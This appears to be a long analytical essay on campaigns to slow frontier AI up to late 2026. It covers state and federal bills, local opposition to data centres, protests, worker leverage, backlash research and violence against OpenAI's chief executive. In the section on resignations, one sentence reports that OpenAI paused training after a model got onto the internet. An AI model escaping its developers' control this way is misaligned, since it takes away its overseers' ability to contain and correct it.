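The RAISE Act that New York legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk. Governor Hochul's final version dropped the ban and cut the fines. Advocates did keep a 72-hour deadline for companies to report incidents, which is shorter than California's, and they gained a new state office to oversee developers. The law takes effect in January 2027.

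Professional advocates and a few legislators did most of this work. Encode, the youth group whose narrow campaigns Leicht admires, co-sponsored both Californian bills. That supports his case for small expert organisations. The results also show the limits of such organisations, since they won disclosure requirements but lost every proposed power to prevent a release.

California's law has been in force since January 2026, so it has gone further than the other cases here. It is hard to tell whether the law has changed what any company does, because most of the leading companies published safety plans before it required them. Their continuing to do so is weak evidence of enforcement. Stronger evidence would be the attorney general making a company delay a release because it had not followed its plan.

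### Congress at the end of 2026

The most ambitious proposals in Congress have been introduced but not passed. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would pause advanced AI development, outlaw superintelligence and systems with listed "precursor" traits, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Before the bill was introduced, the law firm Pinsent Masons thought it unlikely to succeed against the Trump administration and a Republican Congress. By November, Casar was describing a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*.

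Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three other proposals. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Main backer | What distinguishes it | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan | Sets no binding federal safety standards | Not law |
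| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model | Not law |
| SAFE AI Act | Has one Republican backer | Puts government evaluators inside companies, makes developers liable for unintended harm to third parties, and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow | Discussion draft |

Any of the three would give the government a power that California's advocates failed to win. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what pause campaigners want, but most of its measures would start 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in mid-2027, those measures would start around the end of 2028, which is late for anyone who expects superintelligence by 2030.

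Bills that haven't passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will also expire. Their sponsors will have to reintroduce them, and Trump could veto any that pass. The proposals are still a considerable change from July 2025, when advocates of regulation could only stop Congress from blocking state regulation.

### What moved the politicians?

Burnham told a committee of senior MPs that his statement came from conversations with AI companies and other leaders, and from the AI Security Institute (Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, a transcript of his evidence). The institute had written to him the day before that AI's abilities could outrun people's ability to control them. He also said that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyber-attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Several hundred people had marched to Downing Street nine days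 earlier, but he did not give the march as a reason.

By his account, expert work and incidents mattered more than public pressure. But a prime minister has more reason to credit official advice, which makes a decision look considered, than to admit that a crowd or a lobby group influenced him. Public concern may also have made the advice easier to act on. The institute he relied on exists partly because earlier insiders persuaded Rishi Sunak's government to take the danger seriously in 2023.

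Campaigners and their allies in Parliament had texts ready before events gave other politicians a reason to read them. Sobel proposed NC12 in March 2026, so the hack of Hugging Face in July can't have inspired it. Jacob Coxon's resignation can't have inspired Sobel's ban either, because Sobel introduced the bill in the same week and someone had to write it first.

We can't infer much more than that from the timing. Between June, when NC12 failed to get a vote, and Burnham's statement in November, AI agents attacked companies and governments, Coxon resigned, and the heads of AI companies called for slower development. Britain also got a new prime minister, who gave his AI minister a seat in cabinet meetings. Any one of these events could by itself have changed the government's position.

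Experiments can separate the effects of pressure and persuasion. Bergan and Cole (2015), in *Call Your Legislator*, randomly chose which Michigan legislators would receive calls from constituents about an anti-bullying bill. The calls made legislators about 12 percentage points more likely to support it. Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2024), in *The Limits of Lobbying*, randomised which state legislators professional lobbyists would approach, and found no effect in any of four experiments. Together these results favour public pressure over lobbying, though the anti-bullying bill threatened no industry, and a few dozen calls stand out more in a state legislature than in Congress.

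Nobody has run such an experiment on AI, but ControlAI is well placed to do it. It has about 50,000 subscribers in Britain and a long list of MPs who haven't signed its statement. It could choose 200 of those MPs at random, brief 50 of them, ask constituents to write to another 50, do both with a third 50 and neither with the last 50. A year later it could compare how many in each group had signed the statement, spoken in a debate or voted for an amendment.

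## What pressure on companies and data centres has done

Residents who want to stop a data centre can often appeal to their local council instead of legislators, because a developer usually has to ask a town or county to rezone the land, and the council can refuse. Opponents across the United States have made many such appeals since 2024, but the best-known figures for their successes include many projects that may still go ahead.

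### Stopped or only delayed?

Most of the figures that campaigners quote come from Data Center Watch, a research project of the AI intelligence company 10a Labs. Its *Q1 2026* (2026) lists at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition "blocked or delayed" between January and March 2026. Fortune reports that the number of opposition groups rose from 396 to 833 in the same quarter, and that they covered 49 states. For 2025, Data Center Watch's *Q3-Q4 2025 UPDATE* gives a total of at least $156 billion, and Fortune reports 48 projects.

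The figures that campaigners repeat are therefore accurate, but they combine blocked projects with delayed ones. If a lawsuit holds up a project for a year, the developer may still build all of it. Exponent (2025) quotes the first Data Center Watch report as finding $18 billion of projects blocked over two years and another $46 billion delayed, so opponents had stopped only 28% of the total. At the same rate, they would have stopped about $44 billion of the $156 billion in projects blocked or delayed in 2025.

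Two other firms count only projects that opponents stopped. Heatmap Pro, a market intelligence service, looks for cancellations in regulatory filings, local news and a survey of officials (Heatmap News, *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026*, 2026). Relae, a climate company formerly called Carbon Direct, runs its own tracker (Johnson, *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled*, 2026). The table compares their counts with Data Center Watch's, including the second-quarter figures from TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026).

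| Who counts | What they count | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | 2025 | 48 projects, at least $156 billion |
| Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | January–March 2026 | At least 75 projects, about $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | April–June 2026 | 45 projects, $68 billion |
| Heatmap Pro | Cancelled after local opposition | 2025 | At least 25 projects |
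| Heatmap Pro | Cancelled after local opposition | January–September 2026 | At least $260 billion, about half of it since July |
| Relae | Stopped by local opposition | July–September 2026 | 16 projects, $64 billion |

For July to September 2026, Heatmap's total is twice Relae's. Heatmap thinks its figure is too low, because only about 60% of projects disclose their cost. But the totals could also be too high, because an announced cost is a poor guide to what a developer would have spent, and some developers apply for several sites when they need only one. All three firms also sell research or advice to businesses, so they have little reason to understate the opposition. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks the industry's construction, agrees that opponents and shortages have delayed some sites but disputes claims that delays are everywhere.

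The number of cancelled projects is more reliable than their total value. Heatmap counted 25 cancellations in 2025 and more than 20 in early 2026, and Relae counted 16 last summer. Together that makes more than 60, not including the spring.

### From petition to decision

In Wake County, North Carolina, the developer of a proposed data centre withdrew after residents petitioned and protested. They objected to the data centre's water use, its effect on air quality and its cost. Lorraine McAvoy, a resident, told local media that the developer wouldn't pay for the infrastructure the site needed and that the cost "goes to the people, the consumers of the utility".

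A developer who expects to lose a vote has good reason to withdraw first, because in many places a formal refusal prevents another application for the same land for about a year. Of the 16 projects that Relae counted last summer, councils formally refused seven, zoning bans ended four and developers withdrew the other five, according to *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026). A developer who withdraws may apply again. Tract, for example, withdrew its plan for a 700-acre campus in Chesterfield, Virginia, in 2025 but intended to resubmit it, according to Avison Young's *U.S. data center update* (2025).

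Opponents in Ypsilanti, Michigan, have had a harder time, because the builder there is the University of Michigan, which generally doesn't have to follow local zoning. It plans a data centre with Los Alamos National Laboratory, partly for nuclear weapons research. In These Times' *Elected Officials Are Facing a Reckoning Over Their Collusion with Big AI*, which one of the opponents co-wrote, describes two years of objections. More than 100 people gathered at the site on 8 August 2026. Ten days later, local officials, who couldn't refuse the building, tried to restrict its electricity and water. The township's trustees voted unanimously for a six-month moratorium on large electrical works, and the water board said it wouldn't supply data centres for up to a year. The university has since confirmed that it will build there anyway.

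Private developers can sometimes override a refusal too. Saline, another Michigan community, voted against a $16 billion data centre intended for OpenAI. The developer sued, the township settled, and construction began within weeks. TechRadar's *59% of American oppose AI data centers being built in their community* reports that other developers have started to fight back and win. A small town may not be able to afford the lawyers to defend its decision.

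### Does a blocked site make AI safer?

Few of these residents are trying to prevent extinction, but they might reduce the risk by leaving frontier companies with less computing power. The capacity lost so far is small. Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026) reports that the 25 projects cancelled in 2025 would have used 4.7 gigawatts of electricity, while analysts expect American data centres to need 106 gigawatts by 2035. According to Industrial Info Resources, developers plan to start work on 2,441 data centres between 2026 and 2028, at a cost of $2.48 trillion. Even Heatmap's $260 billion is about a tenth of that.

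If local opposition left a company with 10% less computing power than it had planned, and its computing power doubled every year, the company would reach any given level only about eight weeks late. Its most dangerous work might be delayed even less, because the company would decide what to cut. If it had nine gigawatts instead of ten, it could still carry out its largest training run, which might need one gigawatt, and ration free chatbots instead.

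Some of the blocked construction probably moves elsewhere. Vincent (2026), in *CBRE*, reports that construction reached a record in the first half of 2026 and that Atlanta overtook Northern Virginia, long the industry's centre. This is weak evidence of displacement, since cheap land and available power also attract developers. The same report gives a vacancy rate of 1.4% in the main markets, which suggests that companies can't easily rent space elsewhere when they lose a site. Blocking a site therefore probably delays the company somewhat, even if it builds the same data centre in another county.

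Local officials seem to expect projects to move. When Google proposed a $2 billion data centre in Hermantown, Minnesota, the neighbouring city of Superior, Wisconsin, passed a one-year moratorium. Harpersville, Alabama, took a similar step after developers approached nearby towns (Data Center Watch, 2026, *Briefing 09/24/2026*). New York now has a year-long moratorium on the largest new data centres, and Texas has paused new connections to its grid. These statewide measures are much harder to avoid than a township's, although a company could still build in another state or abroad.

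Companies can also address residents' complaints and still build the data centre. In January 2026 Microsoft promised to pay enough for electricity that its data centres wouldn't raise residents' bills, and to stop asking for local property tax breaks. This is a real change in conduct, which residents of Wake County might well have welcomed. But it makes data centres easier to build, so it is a setback for people worried about superintelligence.

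### How institutions hold out

Frontier companies need permission to build a data centre but not to train a model in it, so people who object to the training need another way to put pressure on the company. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) compares 43 cases in which people made demands of whoever built, used or regulated an AI system. Institutions resisted in six main ways: they denied responsibility, played down the harm, disputed the challengers' right to bring a case, defended the system as the best choice, conceded something small and delayed the rest, or kept evidence secret. In Peculiar, Missouri, for example, a data centre developer required non-disclosure agreements that stopped elected representatives from telling residents about the project.

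Campaigners won quickly when the harm was immediate, someone was clearly to blame and the institution had an easy alternative. In August 2020 the British government abandoned an algorithm for setting A-level grades within days of the results. Students knew which grades they had lost, and their teachers had already submitted assessments that the government could use instead. The 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause met none of these conditions. The harm was in the future, nobody could yet point to a victim, and the companies would have had to stop their main business.

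Pi and colleagues also found that a formal win may change little in practice. After a lawsuit that began in 2012, Idaho agreed in 2017 to replace a formula that set care budgets for disabled people, but it still hadn't finished doing so by 2026. The study covers well-publicised cases chosen for their variety, so it can't show how often challenges succeed.

### Hunger strikes and a broken promise

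Transformer notes that the hunger strikers of September 2025 addressed the companies directly, whereas climate activists who fast usually make demands of a government. Guido Reichstadter of Stop AI sat outside Anthropic's San Francisco office and called on the company to give up the race to superintelligence, but it didn't. In London, Michaël Trazzi asked only that Demis Hassabis say publicly that Google DeepMind would stop developing frontier models if the other major companies did too. The company replied with a general statement about its commitment to safety.

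By February 2026 Hassabis had said he would support a pause in principle if everyone else stopped too, which is close to what Trazzi wanted. Nothing shows that the strike caused this, and many other people had asked Hassabis the same question. The condition also made this an easy thing to say, and DeepMind has continued to release models.

PauseAI's campaign against DeepMind had a better target because it concerned a promise the company had already made. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google and other companies had agreed to be open about how they test their most capable models. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public without a safety report. It published a short one about three weeks later, which critics said left out important details. PauseAI protested outside DeepMind's London office that June and then organised an open letter, which 60 British parliamentarians signed.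 The signatories asked the company to publish its safety evaluations when it releases a model and to name the outside bodies that tested it.

Google DeepMind told TIME that it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers, including Britain's AI Security Institute, had checked the model. It had earlier described the March release as experimental. Google launched Gemini 3 Pro that November and published a safety report the same month. PauseAI may deserve some credit for that, along with the journalists and researchers who had criticised the company before the protest. The change is modest because a company can publish a thorough report on a dangerous model and still release it.

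### A public verdict and a lawsuit

In November 2026, the Center for AI Safety organised a similar complaint against Anthropic, a statement calling it "not a safe AI company" because it warned about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its commitment to pause unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind. The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, and the organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

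When Anthropic dropped the commitment, it argued that stopping alone would help nobody if its rivals carried on. The statement gives the company little reason to reconsider, and it has shown no sign of restoring the commitment. But Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and its reputation for caution helps it attract customers and researchers. A verdict from respected scientists could therefore harm it more than a hunger strike would, though two and a half weeks is too short to tell.

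The most ambitious demand came on 12 November, when Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models. The non-profits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote the companies' leaders on the danger, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*.

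One advantage of these laws is that a judge can order a company to stop an unfair practice without waiting for the legislature. But private plaintiffs must show that the practice has cost them money or property. California's Supreme Court held in 2023 that an organisation can sometimes meet this test by showing that it had to divert resources to deal with the practice, so the non-profits may meet it too. Persuading a judge to halt an industry over a harm that hasn't happened yet will be much harder. No court has ruled on the case, and nothing suggests that it has changed what the companies do. Even an unsuccessful suit could be useful if it got far enough to make the companies hand over internal documents about risk.

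### Workers who can stop the work

The clearest win on AI through collective action came from film and television writers, whose employers couldn't do without them. About 11,500 writers went on strike in May 2023, with limits on AI among their demands. The studios at first offered only annual meetings to discuss the technology. After 148 days, they agreed that text written by AI wouldn't count as a writer's work, so they couldn't use it to reduce a writer's credit or pay. They also agreed not to make writers use AI, and to tell writers when any material they were given came from AI. The contract left open whether studios could train AI on old scripts.

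The writers had leverage for several reasons. Their union covered nearly everyone who wrote for the major studios, and it forbade members to work for a studio during the strike, so the studios couldn't simply hire other experienced writers. Actors joined them in July and shut down most of the remaining production. The studios were losing films and series worth far more than the AI rules would cost them. And in 2023 no chatbot could write a script the studios would have wanted to film. However, the agreement bound only companies that use AI, so developers such as OpenAI could carry on as before.

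Engineers at frontier companies could in theory stop the work. In November 2023 more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft after the board dismissed Sam Altman, and within days he was back in charge. No outside campaign has moved a frontier company so fast. But the staff were acting to restore their chief executive, and many owned shares whose value depended on the company's growth, which would give them a reason not to strike for a pause.

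Staff have won narrower demands. About 4,000 Google employees signed a letter in 2018 against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse military drone footage, and Google decided not to renew the contract. The Pentagon found other suppliers, and in 2025 Google dropped the pledge it had made after the protest not to build AI for weapons. Employees who opposed Project Nimbus, a cloud contract with the Israeli government, were unsuccessful. Pi and colleagues report that the contract's terms prevent Google from withdrawing the service, and Google dismissed about 50 people after sit-ins in 2024. At OpenAI that year, Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement, even though refusing put his shares at risk. After journalists reported on the agreements, OpenAI released former employees from them.

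Some of those who resigned in autumn 2026 also made broader complaints. Jacob Coxon said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary. It did pause some of its training that September, but it did so because a model had got onto the internet, not in response to the resignations.

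On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. The best reason to follow this advice is that careful researchers make a company look responsible and help make its models good enough to sell. The best reason to stay is that if only the careful people leave, less careful people will decide what is safe enough. The effect of leaving depends largely on whether people leave together, because a company can replace one safety researcher in a few weeks but would struggle to replace half its engineers.

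A credible threat to leave may also achieve more than leaving, since a company has no reason to bargain with people who have already left. The nearly 1,400 employees who called for ways to slow automated AI research could refuse to support the next training run until they get them. They would have to act soon, because AI agents already do part of the companies' research, and a walkout by engineers will matter less as the agents do more of it.

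## Can mobilisation backfire?

Many of the tactics open to campaigners are unpopular. A walkout by engineers would hurt a company without annoying the public, but most campaigners aren't engineers. Anton Leicht predicts that protesters will discredit AI experts, appear to be paid, and lose control of their demands. Other critics fear that warnings of extinction will drive someone to violence, or that AI will become as partisan an issue as climate change.

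### Do disruptive protesters put people off?

*The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments in which people read about protesters who either behaved moderately or did something more extreme, such as blocking a motorway or vandalising property. The extreme protesters won less support for their movement in all six. In five, the bad impression they made also reduced support for the cause itself. Even people who shared the protesters' politics reacted this way. For example, Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that conservatives felt less favourable towards anti-abortion activists who blocked the entrance to a clinic. Activists don't seem to expect this. The researchers surveyed 121 of them, nearly all at least somewhat willing to use extreme tactics, and found that they thought such tactics would win the public over.

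Colin Davis, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, got a different result on support for a cause when he kept the protest the same and varied how a news report described it. In the Cabot Institute's *Just Stop Oil* (2022), he writes that unflattering reports made readers like the protesters less but didn't change their support for the protesters' demands. Davis studied only non-violent protests, while some of the extreme protesters in the other experiments threatened or harmed people, which may partly explain why the results differ. He has also belonged to a climate group that breaks the law, so he isn't neutral. But Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two studies by another team, with 178 Australian students and 511 British adults, which also found that disruption alienated people from the activists but not from climate action.

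A *radical flank effect* occurs when a movement's most extreme members help or harm its moderates. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two experiments on this effect with 2,772 people. In the second, some participants read that a climate group held marches and teach-ins, while others read that it damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones at employees' cars. Everyone then read the same description of another, moderate group. Average support for the moderate group was 69 out of 100 among people who had read about the marches and teach-ins, and 73 among those who had read about the property damage and stone-throwing.

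The moderates benefited because they looked reasonable by comparison. Only the radicals' tactics, not their demands, had this effect. A group that demanded an end to fossil fuels within a year helped the moderates no more than one with a fifteen-year plan for cars and heating. So these experiments offer little support for the hope that Stop AI's demand for a permanent ban will make PauseAI's call for a pause look modest.

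Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that their design favours a positive result, because participants read about the two groups one after the other. Someone who sees a news item about Stop AI in March and hears of PauseAI in June may assume they are the same group. The benefit also looks small outside the laboratory. Support for Friends of the Earth rose by less than three percentage points around the week in November 2022 when Just Stop Oil blocked London's orbital motorway, and a UN climate summit was in the news at the time.

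### A hundred real articles

Most of these experiments used invented protests. Vandeweerdt's *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* gives preliminary results from a British trial that used real ones. Her team collected every mainstream news article about disruptive environmental protest over two years and picked 100 at random, favouring those with more readers. Each of 2,573 people read one article, and a control group of 649 read none.

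| Measure | Control group | Effect of reading one article |
|---|---|---|
| Names the environment as a top problem facing Britain | 13% | Up 13 |
| Supports three environmental policies, on average | 47% | Up 3 |
| "I see myself as an environmentalist" | 54% | Down 5 |
| Concern about climate change; intention to act | Not given | No measurable change |

Vandeweerdt doesn't say whether the changes are percentage points, but they probably are. A relative rise of 13% would take the first figure only from 13% to about 15%, and a trial this size couldn't reliably detect that. If they are percentage points, one article doubled the share of people who named the environment. Some of that effect must be short-lived, since people who have just read about the environment will have it in mind. The gain in policy support matters more but is less certain. Vandeweerdt reports that it is outside the margin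 of error, but in a simple comparison of groups this size, chance could easily produce a gap of three points.

Her team leans towards thinking the protests did more good than harm. They asked twelve colleagues whether the gain in policy support or the drop in environmentalist identity was more important. Six leaned towards the gain, one chose the drop, and five were too unsure to say. The drop in identity may be the more worrying result for AI campaigners, who need recruits. The control group read nothing, so the trial compares publicity with no publicity. That comparison is relevant to a small group whose polite march would get no coverage, but it can't show whether a polite march with the same coverage would have done better.

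### How a hated group can raise an issue

Insulate Britain began blocking motorways in September 2021 to demand that the government insulate the country's homes. In a YouGov poll reported by The London Economic, six in ten adults opposed the protests and 64% thought this sort of disruption was a hindrance. By Davis's count, the word "insulation" appeared twice as often in British newspapers in the following months. The count didn't include "insulate", so the group's name doesn't explain the rise. Reporters covering a blocked motorway have to say why the protesters are there, so even angry drivers may learn that British homes leak heat.

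Earthbound Report's *What can we learn from Insulate Britain?* (2022) quotes Insulate Britain's announcement in February 2022 that it had failed. Labour made insulation a central policy that April, and in November the Conservative government announced a £1 billion insulation scheme. Climate Emergency Fund's *Great Britain dedicates 1 billion pounds to home insulation* credits the protests, but the fund pays for disruptive climate campaigns, so it has an interest in saying they work. Household energy bills had also risen by about half in April 2022, which gave both parties a strong reason to care about insulation even without the road blockades.

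For *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* (2026), Berglund, Davis and Finnerty asked 250 people in July 2023 about Just Stop Oil, the group that threw soup at a Van Gogh. 83% had heard of it, but only 17 people could say that it opposed new oil and gas production. Even so, after a surge in coverage of the group, the number of newspaper articles mentioning oil and gas licences rose from 106 in March 2023 to 1,304 in August. Public concern about climate change barely changed. The clearest harm was to protesters in general, because ministers cited Just Stop Oil when they toughened the law on demonstrations. If an AI group used similar tactics, PauseAI could face tighter restrictions too, even though it has never blocked anything.

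Few people have a settled view of extinction from AI, so AI campaigners have more to lose from a bad impression than climate campaigners do, and perhaps more to gain from attention. In a British survey that Berglund and colleagues commissioned, 82% of respondents already thought climate change was important, so protesters who irritated them were unlikely to change their minds. Stanford Graduate School of Business likewise says that extreme protest is unlikely to shift opinion on a cause that people have long debated.

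### Threats and violence

In November 2025, OpenAI told staff at its San Francisco headquarters to shelter in place after callers told police that a co-founder of Stop AI was threatening to kill people at the company's offices (Goldman 2026, *Pause AI and Stop AI*). He had disappeared after allegedly assaulting one of the group's leaders during a dispute in which he reportedly suggested abandoning non-violence. Stop AI says it removed him in 2025. He was still missing in April 2026.

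Early on 10 April 2026, a 20-year-old man allegedly attacked Sam Altman's home and then tried to break into OpenAI's headquarters, where police arrested him. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that by July a judge had set a date for a preliminary hearing, but the case had gone no further. Police arrested two other people over a separate incident at the house that weekend, then released them while the investigation continued. Transformer reports that the two had no known connection to the first man.

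PauseAI and Stop AI condemned both the threat and the attack, and said the man arrested in April had never been a member of either group. He had posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat over two years, and PauseAI says none of them explicitly called for violence. On Stop AI's forum he asked whether talking about violence would get him banned. Someone told him firmly that it would, and he stopped posting. The rule kept violent talk off the forum, but it couldn't change what he was thinking, and his silence meant that nobody there could notice it.

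Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic, told Goldman that apocalyptic rhetoric can radicalise "young, anxious followers" even if it doesn't call for violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against confusing people who campaign for regulation with people who want to destroy technology. He thinks ignoring the campaigners feeds the resentment that leads to violence, as it did with the Luddites.

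Weiss-Blatt is probably right that belief in imminent extinction can contribute to violence, since the arrested man had written about it himself. But he didn't necessarily get the belief from campaign groups, because he could have found the same warnings in bestselling books and AI executives' own statements. Transformer points out that decades of dire climate warnings have not led to the violence one might expect if such warnings reliably radicalised people. That is only partly reassuring, because AI campaigners blame far fewer people than climate campaigners do, often by name. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, argues that non-violent groups give frightened people "something other than violence to do". This is plausible, but nobody can count the attacks these groups may have prevented.

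Careless language is easier to control. The Center for AI Safety parted with John Sherman about two weeks after hiring him to run its public engagement, when clips surfaced of him saying that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut down the companies' work.

There is little evidence of how the public reacted to the April attack. Transformer found people on Reddit and Instagram celebrating it, some under their full names, but a few jokes can't show what most people thought. Quinnipiac's polling is slightly more useful. It found that Americans' expectations of AI hardly changed between March and September, which suggests that the attack didn't improve their opinion of AI. The attack may still have damaged their opinion of campaigners, which Quinnipiac's question didn't measure.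 Research on the riots of 1968, which lost the Democrats votes, suggests that repeated violence would be much worse than one attack.

The attack immediately made organisers' work harder. Holly Elmore was travelling to Washington for a peaceful demonstration and meetings with members of Congress when it happened, and she spent the trip answering questions about a man she had never worked with.

### Will AI become a party issue?

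Americans are still much closer together on AI than on climate change. The Future of Life Institute found in February 2026 that 89% of Kamala Harris voters and 73% of Trump voters preferred human control and strict rules to fast, lightly regulated development, a gap of 16 points. The institute campaigns for such rules, and its wording probably raised both figures. But the Associated Press, which does not campaign for them, also found in its September poll that most Republicans thought AI was moving too fast. In 2022, Pew Research Center found a gap of 55 points on a different question about climate change, with 78% of Democrats and 23% of Republicans seeing it as a major threat to the country.

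The small partisan gap on AI could still widen. In the late 1990s, about half of each party told Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008, about three-quarters of Democrats said so, compared with roughly four in ten Republicans. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US told Transformer that campaigners must avoid the same outcome for AI "at all costs".

In 2023, during the argument over North Sea oil, a Conservative minister called Labour the "political wing of Just Stop Oil", an unpopular protest group. Between May and July, Conservative voters swung towards new drilling, while Labour and Liberal Democrat voters moved slightly the other way. Berglund and colleagues think the government's arguments caused the swing, since few people knew what Just Stop Oil wanted. But the group's unpopularity gave ministers a way to discredit their opponents by linking them to it. Opinion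 had moved back by February 2025.

Campaigners have tried to prevent this with cross-party coalitions. The Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026 calls for human control of AI, protection for children, limits on concentrated power and legal liability for companies. It also calls for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe. Its signatories include the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, the former Obama adviser Susan Rice, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, a teachers' union and the president of the National Association of Evangelicals. Meredith Whittaker of Signal, who usually stresses the harm AI does today, also signed it.

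The list of signatories makes it harder to dismiss worry about AI as a left-wing cause. Bannon's signature matters more than most because his audience helped defeat the moratorium on state AI laws in 2025. But signing a declaration is much easier than agreeing on a law. A conservative who wants to protect families may still reject a new federal agency. One signatory, the Project Liberty Institute, said some of the liability provisions would need more work.

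Support in Congress is less bipartisan than support for the declaration. Democrats and Bernie Sanders, who sits with them, lead most of the main proposals to regulate frontier AI, and the SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer. The largest protests of the autumn also leaned left, with climate groups and unions among their organisers. President Trump could point to all of this if he decided to attack the movement, though for now he would be opposing many of his own voters.

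### Who pays?

PauseAI's largest single funder is the Future of Life Institute, according to Goldman. The institute also published the 2023 letter that inspired PauseAI's name. Transformer reports that Marc Andreessen has dismissed efforts to warn the public about AI as propaganda funded by "unaccountable dark money". Dark money usually means political spending by hidden donors, so the term poorly describes PauseAI's best-known backer. The complaint is also odd because Andreessen's own side raised more than $140 million for its super PACs.

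A better criticism is that the institute pays for polls that show support for a halt, funds a group that marches for one, and backed a declaration that the group then signed. A senator might take the polls, the march and the declaration as three separate signs of public feeling, although one organisation helped bring about all of them. Independent pollsters also find that most Americans want slower development, so the institute's role doesn't make the feeling false. But because of that role, campaigners should cite the independent pollsters first.

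Donations haven't produced large crowds, either. Eastman, who called the September protests manufactured, also described the marchers outside OpenAI and Anthropic as "a small but vocal contingent". Donors mostly pay for staff and organising, and turnout still depends on people wanting to come.

### Have other causes taken over?

Leicht expected jobs, the environment and dislike of technology companies to crowd out concern about extinction. The groups that began by campaigning about extinction have mostly continued to do so. Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in May 2023 to halt dangerous frontier AI, and some of its marchers were still calling for that in November 2026. In a statement after the lockdown, reproduced in *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*, Stop AI repeated its demand for a permanent global ban on superintelligence. Stop AI had also raised jobs early on, when the co-founder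 who later disappeared said in a press release that life would not be worth living if AI took over people's work and scientific discoveries.

Stop the AI Race has changed its demands more. In March 2026 its protesters wanted chief executives to promise to pause if everyone else did. By October it had joined Irreplaceable's call for a freeze that a weak law could end.

The December march in London fits Leicht's prediction only superficially, because Pull the Plug had campaigned mainly on present harms from the start. Other causes organised their own march rather than taking over an extinction group, and the two kinds of campaign now compete for attention.

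Concern about AI risk has also influenced some people who started with other causes. Irreplaceable's founders came from other causes, yet their walkout page put extinction first, and Sanders moved from calling for a moratorium on data centres to calling for a ban on superintelligence. None of these alliances has yet had to choose between its demands.
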